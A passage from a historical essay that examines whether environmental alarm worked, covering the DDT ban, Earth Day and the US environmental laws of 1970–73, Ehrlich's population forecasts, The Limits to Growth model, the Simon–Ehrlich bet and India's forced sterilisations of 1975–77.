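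The early results were small. Congress changed the pesticide law to require labels to address safety, as Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds* describes, but DDT stayed on sale. Pressure through the courts eventually helped remove it. The founders of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) sued in Suffolk County, New York, with evidence that ospreys there were breeding poorly and that their unhatched eggs contained high concentrations of DDT. EDF's *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar* traces the national ban to that case. In 1969 a federal commission recommended ending DDT use within two years, except where health required it.

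The decision then fell to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which the Nixon administration had set up in 1970. The agency held months of hearings on whether to cancel DDT's registrations, without which nobody could legally sell it. In April 1972 the hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended keeping them. According to *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (2020), he saw no evidence that DDT caused mutations or birth defects in people, and considered the evidence on human cancer inconclusive. He accepted that DDT harmed wildlife but thought its value as a pesticide outweighed the harm.

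William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, reviewed the case himself and overruled Sweeney on 14 June. He cancelled nearly all remaining uses, citing unacceptable risks to the environment and potential harm to human health. The manufacturers appealed because he had gone too far, and EDF appealed because he had left room for public health uses. Both lost, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974).

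The two men agreed that DDT killed wildlife but disagreed about how much that mattered, so more facts about birds would not have settled the case, though ten years of public argument may have. *Early history of EPA* (2015) treats the decision as evidence that public pressure could change the agency's policy. It also notes that several states had already acted and that the political consequences for Ruckelshaus were not prohibitive.

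Farmers had already stopped using most of their DDT before the ban. According to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), American use peaked in 1959 at nearly 80 million pounds and fell to about 13 million by 1971. The agency attributed the decline to resistant insects, better alternatives, government restrictions and growing concern about side effects. The decline began three years before *Silent Spring*, so the book cannot have started it. The ban still made a measurable difference, since bald eagles and ospreys recovered, and no later administration reversed it.

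### The malaria charge

The most serious accusation against Carson is that she killed people. In 1971 Thomas Jukes, a chemist who had worked for the pesticide maker American Cyanamid, argued that an American ban would create a worldwide prejudice against DDT and wreck the campaign against malaria. A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) says that the ban killed more people than Hitler. In 2007, the centenary of Carson's birth, libertarian think tanks spread the charge widely.

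The claim is wrong about the American order, because Ruckelshaus exempted public health uses and manufacturers could still export DDT. Mosquitoes had also begun to develop resistance to DDT well before 1972. Carson described how insects evolved resistance and forced people to find ever deadlier poisons, and Kennedy's committee warned in 1963 that malarial mosquitoes could pass their resistance on. Environment & Society Portal reports that resistance was appearing everywhere by the early 1970s because farmers had overused DDT, and that the World Health Organization stopped using it against malaria reluctantly, and not because of *Silent Spring*. If that is right, the restraint Carson wanted on farms would have kept DDT useful against malaria for longer.

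Jukes's original claim is harder to dismiss than Crichton's, because an exemption in American law does not prove that foreign governments and donors felt free to use DDT. To show that the prejudice caused deaths, someone would need to find places where officials abandoned DDT under pressure while it still worked, and count the extra deaths. Anyone who blames Carson for millions of deaths is assuming that this happened on a vast scale and that she caused it. Many countries still spray DDT inside houses to control malaria.

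### What did the work

The dead birds seem to have done more to prompt action against pesticides than the warnings about survival did. They appear in the 1963 report, the osprey lawsuit and the 1972 decision, and even Sweeney accepted the evidence about them. Kennedy's panel and Ruckelshaus could act without believing that pesticides threatened all life. The robin was persuasive partly because readers could trace its connection to the larger danger, from leaf to worm to bird and perhaps to themselves.

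The fable and the fallout comparison mattered earlier, in getting people to read about chlorinated hydrocarbons. Robert Rudd's *Pesticides and the Living Landscape* (1964) provides a rough test of this, because it reached the same conclusions in a book for scientists. Krupke and colleagues cite an ecologist who complained that Carson's opponents largely ignored it. But Rudd's book came out two years after hers, and he wasn't famous. Carson already had several bestsellers, and her fame was the most important reason for *Silent Spring*'s success, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Comparing the two books therefore can't show how much of the attention came from her framing and how much from her fame.

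Carson's moderation also had a drawback. The passage that favourable reviewers quoted most was her denial that she wanted to abolish insecticides, and Mart argues that this emphasis let Americans comfortably condemn misuse while leaving farming as it was. The United States eventually banned eight of the twelve pesticides that Carson discussed most often, but farmers bought others, and by 1994 pesticide use on American farms had doubled.

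## Earth Day and the American environmental laws of 1970 to 1973

Getting one insecticide off the American market took ten years of argument. Between 1970 and 1973, Congress and the president enacted laws on air, water, wildlife and almost everything the federal government builds or licenses, and very few members of Congress voted against them. This period gives the strongest support to the idea that environmental alarm worked. But Earth Day cannot have caused all of these laws, because the president had signed one of them before it took place.

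### From the oil spill to the Endangered Species Act

On 28 January 1969 a Union Oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and television showed the blackened beaches to the whole country. *The Prehistory of Earth Day* describes thousands of people in a normally Republican community joining rallies and pickets against the oil industry. On 22 June, oil and rubbish on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire. The same year, Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin proposed a national day of environmental teach-ins, which grew into Earth Day.

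| Date | Event | Main votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1970 | Nixon signs the National Environmental Policy Act | House 372–15; Senate by voice vote |
| 22 April 1970 | First Earth Day | |
| 2 December 1970 | The EPA opens | None; Nixon set it up by a reorganisation plan |
| 31 December 1970 | Nixon signs the Clean Air Act | House 374–1; Senate 73–0 |
| 18 October 1972 | The Clean Water Act passes over Nixon's veto | Senate 52–12; House 247–23 |
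| 28 December 1973 | Nixon signs the Endangered Species Act | Senate 92–0 on its own version; House 355–4 on the final text |

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. It had been law for almost four months by Earth Day. The historian Douglas Brinkley regards its signing as the real climax of the decade's ecological mood, according to *The Problem With Silent Spring Environmentalism*, a critical review of his book in The New Republic.

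Earth Day may have had more influence on the laws that followed it. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, put the turnout at 20 to 25 million, about one American in ten. Politicians noticed, including Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, who were already competing. Nixon expected to face Muskie in the 1972 election, and Muskie was known for his work on pollution. In May 1970 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's organisation published a report accusing Muskie of being soft on industry. Muskie then took an air pollution bill through the Senate that was tougher than the one Nixon had proposed.

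By 1972 Nixon was worried about cost. He vetoed the Clean Water Act over its $24 billion price, and both houses overrode him within about a day, three weeks before the election. His administration then withheld about half the money Congress had authorised for sewage works, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that it had no right to do so.

### What the Clean Air Act required

Carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that comes mainly from car exhausts, shows how the Clean Air Act worked:

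1. The EPA had to set a national limit for the gas in outdoor air, low enough to protect health with a margin of safety. It could not relax the limit because of the cost. In 1971 it chose an average of 9 parts per million over eight hours.
2. Each state then had nine months to submit a plan for meeting the limit, generally within three years of the plan's approval.
3. Carmakers had to cut the gas from new cars by 90 per cent by the 1975 models. That meant going from about 34 grams per mile to 3.4.
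4. If a polluter broke the rules, or the EPA failed to do something the act required, any citizen could sue.

No car on sale could meet the 1975 target, and the manufacturers protested that they could not build one in time. Ruckelshaus gave them an extra year, Congress gave them several more, and the full cut came only with the 1981 models. But in 1975 the companies did start fitting catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust. Hungerman and Moorthy cite an industry figure that the average car on the road emitted 40 per cent less carbon monoxide in 1975 than in 1970.

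The act consists of limits, plans and deadlines, so it fits a management frame. But if the public had been calm, Congress probably would not have set a target that no car could meet.

### Survival and sewage

The language of survival was common by then. Students at the University of Michigan called their group the Environmental Action for Survival Committee, and Rome traces the slogan "Give Earth a Chance" to the buttons they sold. In his 1969 American Heritage essay *Conservation Equals Survival*, the novelist Wallace Stegner mocked Californians who had hidden indoors from a predicted earthquake while breathing smog that he thought should have scared them more. He wrote that "survival of this civilization, perhaps even survival of the living world" was at stake. He thought overpopulation was the root of the trouble, and that people would "either starve or strangle" in their own wastes unless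 they reduced their numbers.

Stegner also repeated a Cornell professor's warning that burning fuel was using up the oxygen in the air. The warning was wrong, because burning all the known coal, oil and gas would use up only a few per cent of the oxygen. Stegner admitted that he found such doctrines hard to accept on a bright Vermont morning. His essay ends with a "land ethic" and praise for people who insist on unsprayed fruit, and it contains little that a senator could have turned into a bill.

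Local campaigners usually talked about problems closer to home. In Idaho Falls, the League of Women Voters wanted a sewage-treatment plant. According to *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, League members put flyers about polluted drinking water into every restaurant menu in town, got milkmen to deliver leaflets, and put up road signs pointing to the sewage outlet on the Snake River ("It's a shocker!"). In New York, Hazel Henderson handed out leaflets to other mothers while walking her baby in the park. Her group, Citizens for Clean Air, grew to more than 20,000 members, about three-quarters of them women. By the end of the decade, the League had organised nearly forty labour, city and conservation groups into a national campaign for clean water.

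Some campaigners used an immediate danger to oppose a more distant one. On 1 November 1961 about 50,000 women in sixty cities left their housework to protest against the nuclear arms race, which could have ended civilisation. Their group, Women Strike for Peace, concentrated on the fallout from weapons tests, and its slogan was "Pure Milk, Not Poison". In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. This reduced the fallout that contaminated milk, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

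### Why the movement grew when it did

Public concern about pollution rose quickly. In 1965 Gallup showed people a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should attend to first. Air and water pollution came ninth, chosen by 17 per cent. In late April 1970, just after Earth Day, 53 per cent chose it, and it came second to crime. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, published these figures in *Environment an enduring concern*, its review of a decade of polls.

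Visible pollution cannot explain a jump like that by itself, because the pollution was not three times worse. The Cuyahoga River had caught fire about a dozen times since the 1860s, and a fire in 1952 did far more damage than the one in 1969 but got little attention outside Ohio. University of Maine's *Latent Signs of Change* gives the usual account of the 1969 fire, in which the image of a burning river shocked the country. The photograph Time magazine printed that year was of the 1952 fire. The 1969 fire got more attention because readers had changed, while the river was much the same.

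Growing wealth cannot by itself explain such a sudden change of opinion either. Samuel Hays, who had described Pinchot's conservation as a project of experts, argued in his 1987 book *Beauty, Health, and Permanence* that the mass environmental movement came from a change in values after the Second World War. Millions of comfortable people had begun to want clean and attractive surroundings as well as goods. His account fits the activists, who were mostly white, well educated and from the suburbs or college towns. It also fits the rise in visits to the national parks, which Coates puts at 33 million in 1950 and 327 million in 1983.

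Gottlieb (2005), in *Forcing the Spring*, argues that historians have defined the movement's ancestors too narrowly. Besides Muir and Pinchot, he includes people such as Alice Hamilton, a doctor who identified industrial poisons in the early 1900s, and Florence Kelley, who campaigned to improve living conditions in industrial cities. People had fought pollution for generations, and he regards Earth Day as the culmination of an era of protest as well as a beginning. If he is right, accounts of a change from management to crisis start from the wrong predecessors. The mothers with leaflets in 1965 had more in common with Hamilton than with Pinchot, and their type of message, about a proximate harm to health, had hardly changed since her time.

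Stewart Udall, who ran the Interior Department from 1961 to 1969, argued that the environmentalism of the 1960s continued the older conservation movement. In American Heritage's *How the Wilderness Was Won*, he calls the events of that decade "the final fruition" of a movement that had begun with the century. He had some reason to, since President Lyndon Johnson signed almost 300 conservation and beautification measures while Udall was in office. Those measures came before the peak of public alarm and established that pollution was a federal responsibility, which President Eisenhower had denied as late as 1960. However, Hungerman and Moorthy report that the major established environmental groups did not play a large part in promoting Earth Day, and that communities mostly made their own arrangements.

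The crisis frame plausibly played a part, but a limited one. It spread at about the right time, and it suited people who had grown up with the threat of nuclear war. The writer Joyce Maynard, who read Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* in 1969, recalled an "end-of-the-world fear" like the one she had felt during the Cuban missile crisis. But students had also learned to organise in the antiwar movement, and television crews had the Santa Barbara oil spill to film. The frame's most distinctive contribution may have been to join causes together. Before 1970, separate groups fought smog, campaigned for wilderness and worried about pesticides. *The Prehistory of Earth Day* argues that Earth Day convinced many Americans that these were all parts of one "environmental crisis". People drawn in by one problem could then support laws about others.

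### The weather on Earth Day

The economists Hungerman and Moorthy studied whether Earth Day had a lasting effect on the places that celebrated it. They compared places where it rained on 22 April 1970 with places where it stayed dry, rather than towns with large and small events, because people who already cared about the environment would have turned out in greater numbers. Rain probably made the events smaller, shorter and duller, but it should have been unrelated to how much a community already cared about the environment. So if the rainy places differed from the dry ones years later, the likely reason was that they had a worse Earth Day.

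They measured how far each county's rainfall that day differed from its average for the date, and looked for effects over the next two decades. A "typical" difference below means one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies across places or people.

- **Attitudes.** Among people who were under 20 on Earth Day, a typical difference in rain (about 4 millimetres) went with a rise of 0.08 standard deviations in opposition to environmental spending, in surveys from 1977 to 1993. On the study's figures, it also cut the share who thought the government spent too little by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 74 per cent. Adults of all ages taken together showed no reliable effect.
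- **Air.** A typical difference in rain went with 0.115 parts per million more carbon monoxide between 1970 and 1988. That is about one twenty-fifth of the general fall over the period.
- **Births.** It also went with a rise of 0.13 standard deviations in the share of babies born with abnormalities between 1980 and 1988.

To test whether chance could produce such results, the economists repeated the calculation with the rain on about 500 other April days between 1968 and 1990. Only about 2 per cent of those days gave as large an effect on young people's opposition to spending, and about 1 per cent gave as large an effect on births. The carbon monoxide result is the least certain of the three, because 8 per cent of the days gave as large an effect.

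The evidence is weakest on how the rain affected attendance. The only direct evidence from 1970 is a survey of about 1,300 young adults, of whom 48 remembered joining a demonstration that year. It suggests that 4 millimetres of rain cut participation by a little under 1 percentage point, though the estimate changes with the method. So a day's rain apparently changed the opinions of about three times as many young people as it kept at home. This is possible if rain also spoiled the events for those who went, or if people influenced their neighbours, but it seems a large effect for one day's rain. The carbon monoxide result also requires a large effect. The economists calculate that if young drivers alone caused the 1975 result, Earth Day must have led them to pollute about 30 per cent less. The result for attitudes is easier to believe, partly because it appears among schoolchildren, whom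 the organisers had particularly wanted to reach.

The study compares places, so it cannot measure Earth Day's effects on the whole country at once, such as its effect on Congress. It also cannot separate the effect of the crisis frame from the effects of the day's other activities. In Albion, Michigan, for example, people cleaned up a stretch of the Kalamazoo River, smashed aluminium cans to sell for scrap, and picked up litter. Rain would have kept children away from these activities as well as from any speeches about environmental catastrophe.

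### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 Anthony Downs, an economist, predicted that the enthusiasm would not last. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces much of his article, which argues that public interest in most domestic problems goes through five stages:

1. The problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. The public suddenly discovers it, often after some dramatic event, and feels both alarm and confidence that the country can solve it quickly.
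3. People realise that solving it will cost a great deal, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes it.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and another problem takes its place.
5. The problem receives only occasional attention, although the agencies and programmes from the second stage usually survive.

Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course if most people did not suffer from it directly, a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and it was not exciting in itself. He expected public interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most issues, because pollution was visible, threatened nearly everyone and had obvious villains.

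The third stage came soon. From 1970, environmentalists used the National Environmental Policy Act to delay an oil pipeline across Alaska. In July 1973 the Senate passed a measure to free the pipeline from further lawsuits under the act, but only with the vice president's casting vote. The Arab oil embargo began that October, and by the end of the year Congress had authorised the pipeline.

Downs's cycle predicted well how public attention to pollution would change. By the middle of the 1970s few Americans named pollution when pollsters asked them an open question about the country's biggest problems, and in January 1996 it came fourteenth on a list of fifteen, according to Resources for the Future's *Public opinion on the environment*. Support for environmental protection did not fall in the same way. The institute's earlier review shows that the share of people who called air pollution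 "very serious" rose from 34 per cent in 1973 to 66 per cent in 1976. In 1977, 47 per cent thought the government was spending too little on the environment and 11 per cent thought it was spending too much. Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, found that support had risen substantially again by the end of the 1980s. Hungerman and Moorthy present their results as the opposite of what Downs predicted, but people can think about a problem less often and still want the government to deal with it.

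The short period of high public concern still matters, because that is when governments act. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on federal organisations and found that their activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist and newspaper columnist, blamed the press for the cycle. She complained in 1995 that reporters first exaggerated a danger by goading extremists into dramatic statements, then sought out doubters, and then dropped the subject. She had watched them do this twice with the environment. By her account, some of the backlash is a reaction to how reporters covered the issue, though campaigners had often supplied the quotations.

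### The Sagebrush Rebellion and "wise use"

The most organised backlash came from the West and was about federal land. In 1976 Congress formally ended the old policy of giving public land away and declared that the federal government would generally keep what it still owned. At about the same time, ranchers, miners and loggers faced new environmental rules on that land. In 1979 Nevada's legislature claimed nearly 50 million acres of federal land, and several other western states made similar claims. Newspapers called the movement the Sagebrush Rebellion, and Ronald Reagan said he was one of the rebels while campaigning for president in 1980.

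None of the states got the land. Some ranchers lost their enthusiasm when they realised that a private owner might charge them more for grazing than Washington did. Reagan's interior secretary, James Watt, a lawyer who had sued the government on behalf of western businesses, instead tried to change how the department used the land. He wanted to open about a billion acres of seabed to oil companies and to stop buying land for parks. Congress blocked some of the drilling. More than a million people signed a petition against him, and the Sierra Club's membership roughly doubled in the early 1980s. He resigned in 1983 after an offensive joke about the members of an advisory panel. The head of the EPA, Anne Gorsuch, had already left that year, after cutting its budget and fighting Congress over documents, and Reagan brought back Ruckelshaus to replace her. Resources for the Future calls the environment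 a "settled" issue, one that can become prominent again when people think their leaders are neglecting it, as many did under Watt.

The vocabulary of resource management was as useful to opponents of regulation as to its supporters. In 1988 western industry groups and landowners met in Reno, Nevada, and adopted the name "wise use" movement. Ron Arnold, the movement's main strategist, borrowed the phrase from Pinchot. Its agenda, published the next year, called for oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, more logging of old forests and a weaker Endangered Species Act. Pinchot had also disliked idle resources, but he had spent his career putting western land under federal control and charging people to use it, while the new movement wanted less of both.

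Like the westerners of 1907, these opponents complained about rules, costs and the federal government. They seldom mentioned the language of survival, though it may have helped produce those rules.

The laws lasted. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1977 and 1990, and amended the Clean Water Act in 1987 over Reagan's veto. But it weakened the Endangered Species Act after the Supreme Court used that law in 1978 to stop the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee and protect a small fish, the snail darter. Congress created a committee that could grant exemptions, and when the committee refused to exempt the dam, Congress did so itself in 1979. In recent years the Supreme Court has narrowed the laws more than Congress has. In 2023 it removed federal protection from many wetlands, and in 2025 it told judges to defer to federal agencies on how much an environmental review has to cover.

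## The Population Bomb, The Limits to Growth and forecasts of collapse

While the laws of the early 1970s dealt mostly with pollution that an inspector could measure, two of the most widely read environmental books of those years warned of disasters that had not happened yet. *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a computer model to argue that industry and population would probably collapse within a century unless people stopped them from growing. Both books used a crisis frame and made claims that later readers could compare with events.

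### Ehrlich's forecast

Ehrlich taught at Stanford University, and few people outside his field had heard of him. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* connects his argument to an earlier warning by William Vogt, who published *Road to Survival* in 1948.

Ehrlich's forecast rested on compound growth. In 1968 the world had about 3.5 billion people and was adding 2 per cent a year, a rate at which the population would double in about 35 years. The populations of many poor countries would double sooner, because medicine had cut death rates and families were still having as many children as before. Farmers would have to double the harvest in the same time to keep people as badly fed as they were. Ehrlich thought this was impossible. Food production per person in poor countries had fallen in the mid-1960s, and after two droughts India depended on American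 wheat. He also thought birth control would work too slowly, since most of the next generation's parents were already alive, so he expected rising deaths to end the growth.

Ehrlich was more certain in some parts of the book than in others. On the opening page he announced that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that no crash programme could prevent the famines. Further on, in a passage that the conservative Christian group American Vision reproduces to attack him, he wrote that if the pessimists were right the famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's", and that if the optimists were right the existing misery would merely continue for perhaps two decades. Later editions changed the dates in the opening to "the 1970s and 1980s", the version quoted in *False Prophets of Doom*, a critical essay on his death in March 2026. Ehrlich also sketched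 three scenarios, the worst of which is described in Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out*, a column in a radical Detroit newspaper. It ends in 1980 with a nuclear war that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors.

Carson had asked for only modest controls on what she described as a threat to all life, but Ehrlich's remedies were as drastic as his forecast. For the United States he proposed taxes on large families, luxury taxes on cots and nappies, prizes for couples who stayed childless, and a federal department with power to bring the population to a reasonable size. Abroad, he wanted to stop sending food to countries he considered beyond saving. An Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought the US government should have pressed India to do it and offered helicopters and surgical instruments. "Coercion?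 Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause," he wrote. The proposal is easier to understand, though no less ugly, if one believes the alternative is mass starvation within ten years.

The book drew little attention at first, but it had sold more than 2 million copies by 1971, according to The Conversation. Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times and became the first president of Zero Population Growth, a new group that campaigned for smaller families and legal abortion. Politicians used similar language. Planetizen's *Whatever Happened to the Population Bomb?* describes film of Nixon warning that people, traffic, crime and pollution would choke American cities by 2000. In 1970 Nixon signed a law creating a national programme of subsidised family planning. He also appointed a commission on population growth, but in 1972 he rejected its advice on abortion and on contraception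 for teenagers. The subsidised clinics were voluntary and are still open. Neither the clinics nor the book started the fall in American birth rates, which began in the late 1950s.

### The model behind The Limits to Growth

The MIT team were Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers, William Behrens and Donella Meadows, whose later complaint about reporters and environmental scares appeared above. The Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists, officials and scientists, had asked for the study. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) explains that the team based their model, World3, on World2, an earlier model by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester.

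World3 follows five main quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial output, food, pollution and the stock of resources that do not renew themselves, such as metal ores and oil. It calculates each one from the others and repeats the calculation for every step in time. The effects form feedback loops, meaning chains of causes that return to where they began:

1. More people have more children, and factories make the machines for more factories. Population and industry therefore both tend to grow like savings at compound interest.
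2. Industry supplies farms with fertiliser and machinery. Food per person rises, and people live longer.
3. Industry uses up resources. As the best deposits go, mining and drilling take a larger share of the world's capital and leave less for new factories.
4. Industry and farming pollute. Pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives, but only after a delay, so growth can go on for years after it has done the damage.

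In the standard run, the team assumed that these relationships would continue as they had since 1900. Output and population keep rising after 1970. Early in the twenty-first century, resources become so expensive to extract that industry can no longer replace its worn-out equipment. As industrial output falls, farms lose their supplies and food runs short. Population keeps growing for some decades because so many people are young, and then falls as death rates rise.

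The other runs show what happens in the model if people change something.

| Run | What the team changed | Result by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Scarce resources bring down industry, then food and population |
| Doubled resources | Twice the original stock | Industry grows for longer, and pollution causes the collapse |
| Plentiful energy and pollution control | Nuclear power, recycling, and three-quarters less pollution for each unit of output | Good farmland runs out and food per person falls |
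| All the technologies together | Also doubled crop yields and perfect birth control | Growth still ends before 2100 |
| Stabilised world | From 1975, births equal deaths and new investment only replaces old equipment; technology also improves | A steady state, with average income about three times the 1970 world level |
| Stabilised, but late | The same policies begin in 2000 | Food and resource shortages before 2100 |

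Doubling the resources helps so little because of compound growth. If known reserves would last s years at the current rate of use, and use grows by a fraction g each year, then

> years left = ln(1 + g × s) ÷ g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The book gave copper 36 years at the current rate. With use growing by 4.6 per cent a year, that becomes 21 years. Five times as much copper would last only 48.

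### Projections and predictions

*The Limits to Growth* described its graphs as "not exact predictions" and omitted the scale on the vertical axis to discourage anyone from reading values from them. It claimed that if growth continued as before, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, and a sudden decline would most probably follow.

Much of the press left out either the condition that growth continue or the time frame of a century. Time magazine introduced the study in January 1972 with a scene of cold furnaces in Pittsburgh and plague survivors farming the strips between Los Angeles freeways, and said this was a "grim inevitability" if growth went on. Later critics, including the journalist Ronald Bailey, took dates from the table of reserves, as though the team had predicted that copper would run out in 1993 and oil in 1992. The table illustrated compound growth, and it included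 a column with five times the reserves because the team expected miners to find more. Still, readers could understandably take a table of years as a forecast, and the book's main conclusion was frightening even when reported accurately.

Miners have since extracted roughly twice the copper that the reserve table listed, and known reserves are now about three times as large as they were then. Like Pinchot's timber arithmetic, the table left out prices.

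The most thorough critique was *Models of Doom* (1973), by H. S. D. Cole, Christopher Freeman and colleagues at the University of Sussex. It objected that World3 has no prices and treats the whole world as a single place, so the model cannot represent trade relieving a shortage in one region. Its best point was that technology in the MIT runs improves in a few single steps while population and industry keep compounding, and compounding growth will always overtake a one-time improvement. When the Sussex group let resource supplies and pollution control improve by a small percentage every year, the collapse no longer occurred within the period the model covers. Freeman called the MIT work "Malthus with a computer", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply.

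The MIT team replied, fairly, that nobody could count on such improvements continuing indefinitely. But this meant that the two sides disagreed about an assumption each had put into the computer, so more runs could not settle the matter.

More recent studies have compared World3 with what happened. In 2008 Graham Turner, a physicist at Australia's national research agency, found that 30 years of data followed the standard run fairly closely. In 2021 the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington found that the data best matched two other runs, one with doubled resources and one with rapid technical progress, and least matched the stabilised world run. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* also cites studies that support the model.

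These results support World3 less than they seem to, because almost every run shows growth until about 2020. Data up to that year can show that the model got the growth roughly right but can hardly test the collapse. Herrington also used a 2004 version of the model, which the team had revised using three more decades of evidence. The decisive years for testing World3 are the 2020s to the 2050s, whereas Ehrlich's deadline passed long ago.

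### Harvests, births and a bet on metals

Ehrlich was wrong about the famine. The famines of the 1970s in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere were terrible, but together they killed a few million people, and war and bad government were major causes. Between 1961 and 2022, world population multiplied by about 2.6 and the cereal harvest by about 3.5. Ehrlich had predicted a substantial rise in the world's death rate, but it fell by more than a third.

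Ehrlich was also wrong about births, though this took longer to become clear. The average woman had about five children in the late 1960s and has fewer than two and a half now. In the video that Planetizen describes, Stewart Brand, a former disciple of Ehrlich's who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, attributes the decline to people moving to cities and escaping poverty. *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful* (Moss, 2026) contrasts the old forecast with the efforts of governments in Singapore, South Korea and much of Europe to persuade people to have more children.

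The best-known test of the two outlooks was a bet. The economist Julian Simon believed that a shortage raises prices, and that high prices lead people to search for new supplies, use less and invent substitutes, until the material ends up cheaper than before. In 1980 he offered to bet that any raw material would fall in price. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper they bought $200 worth of each on 29 September that year. Simon would pay them the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after allowing for inflation, and they would pay him if the total was lower.

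World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket lost more than half its value, so in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was also lucky with his dates. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski checked the same bet for every ten-year period since 1900, and Ehrlich would have won most of them. Metal prices rise and fall with recessions and cartels, and 1980 was a good year to bet on a fall. The bet did show that a growing population need not make metals scarcer within ten years. It didn't measure pollution or wildlife, which have no market price. When Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a second bet on measures such as temperature and forest area, Simon declined.

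### Did the warning prevent the famine?

Some of Ehrlich's defenders argue that the famine did not happen because people heeded the warning. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a public prediction can lead people to act in ways that prevent it from coming true. But anyone who credits a warning with preventing a disaster has to show that people acted after the warning and because of it.

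The Green Revolution, which did most to raise harvests in Asia, began too early to have been a response to *The Population Bomb*. The Rockefeller Foundation started its wheat programme in Mexico in the 1940s, and Norman Borlaug bred short, high-yielding varieties there in the 1950s. In 1966 India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed, and a research institute in the Philippines released a similar rice. An American aid official coined the phrase "Green Revolution" in March 1968, two months before the book appeared. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

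Ehrlich's wording also creates a problem for his defenders. He wrote that hundreds of millions would die "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so if a crash programme prevented the deaths, his prediction was false, even if it was useful.

There is a better case that earlier, quieter warnings helped to prevent famine. Fear of hunger in crowded countries helped to persuade foundations to pay for plant breeding. After the Indian droughts of 1965 and 1966, President Johnson released food aid in small instalments, partly to make the Indian government spend more on farming. Borlaug told his Nobel audience in 1970 that the new crops had only given people a breathing space, and that they still had to curb population growth. So alarm about food probably did help, but mostly as an inside strategy among officials and plant scientists who believed that a crash programme would work.

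Warnings may also have reduced births, since they helped raise money for contraception in poor countries, and good family planning services lead some couples to have fewer children. Yet fertility in Brazil fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to little more than two in 2000 without a national programme to reduce it. The defence that warnings prevented the disaster fits *The Limits to Growth* better in principle, because the book forecast collapse only if nobody acted. But no government adopted its main proposal, an end to growth.

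### Sterilisation in India

The gravest charge against the population campaigners concerns mass sterilisation in India. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Over the next two years, officials sterilised people on a scale no country had attempted before. Sterilisations rose from about 2.7 million in the year to March 1976 to more than 8 million in the following year.

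Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, drove the campaign. According to a history quoted in *Too embarassed to talk about it* (2009), he toured the states, told one chief minister what another had claimed, such as 60,000 operations in two weeks, and urged him to do better. The chief ministers passed targets down to district officials. Some officials withheld ration cards from men who refused the operation, and others stopped paying teachers who failed to bring in enough volunteers. In some places the police rounded men up. A later government inquiry recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

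Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, observes that the famine Ehrlich predicted never came "but the policies he advocated for did". That sequence is correct, but the policies had largely other causes. India had adopted family planning as official policy in 1952, and its officials were using numerical targets and cash payments before Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb*. The book's idea of compulsory vasectomy itself came from an Indian minister.

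Foreigners nevertheless bear some responsibility. American advisers had told Indian leaders since the 1950s that population growth was holding back development. Johnson tied food aid to family planning as well as to farming. Foreign donors kept supporting the programme during the emergency, and Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited in late 1976 and praised the political will behind it. These people believed the crisis was urgent enough to excuse harsh measures, and their alarm helped to fund and justify the programme and to keep foreign criticism quiet. But they had been pressing India for a decade, and mass coercion began only after the government had suspended the elections, courts and newspapers that might have stopped it.

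Gandhi lost the election of March 1977. Malkin, in *The World*, a report for Time, judged that sterilisation did more than any other issue to defeat her. The results fit his view fairly well, since her party lost almost every seat in the northern states, where the sterilisation campaign had been harshest, and held much of the south. The next year sterilisations fell below a million. The coercion had also damaged voluntary family planning.

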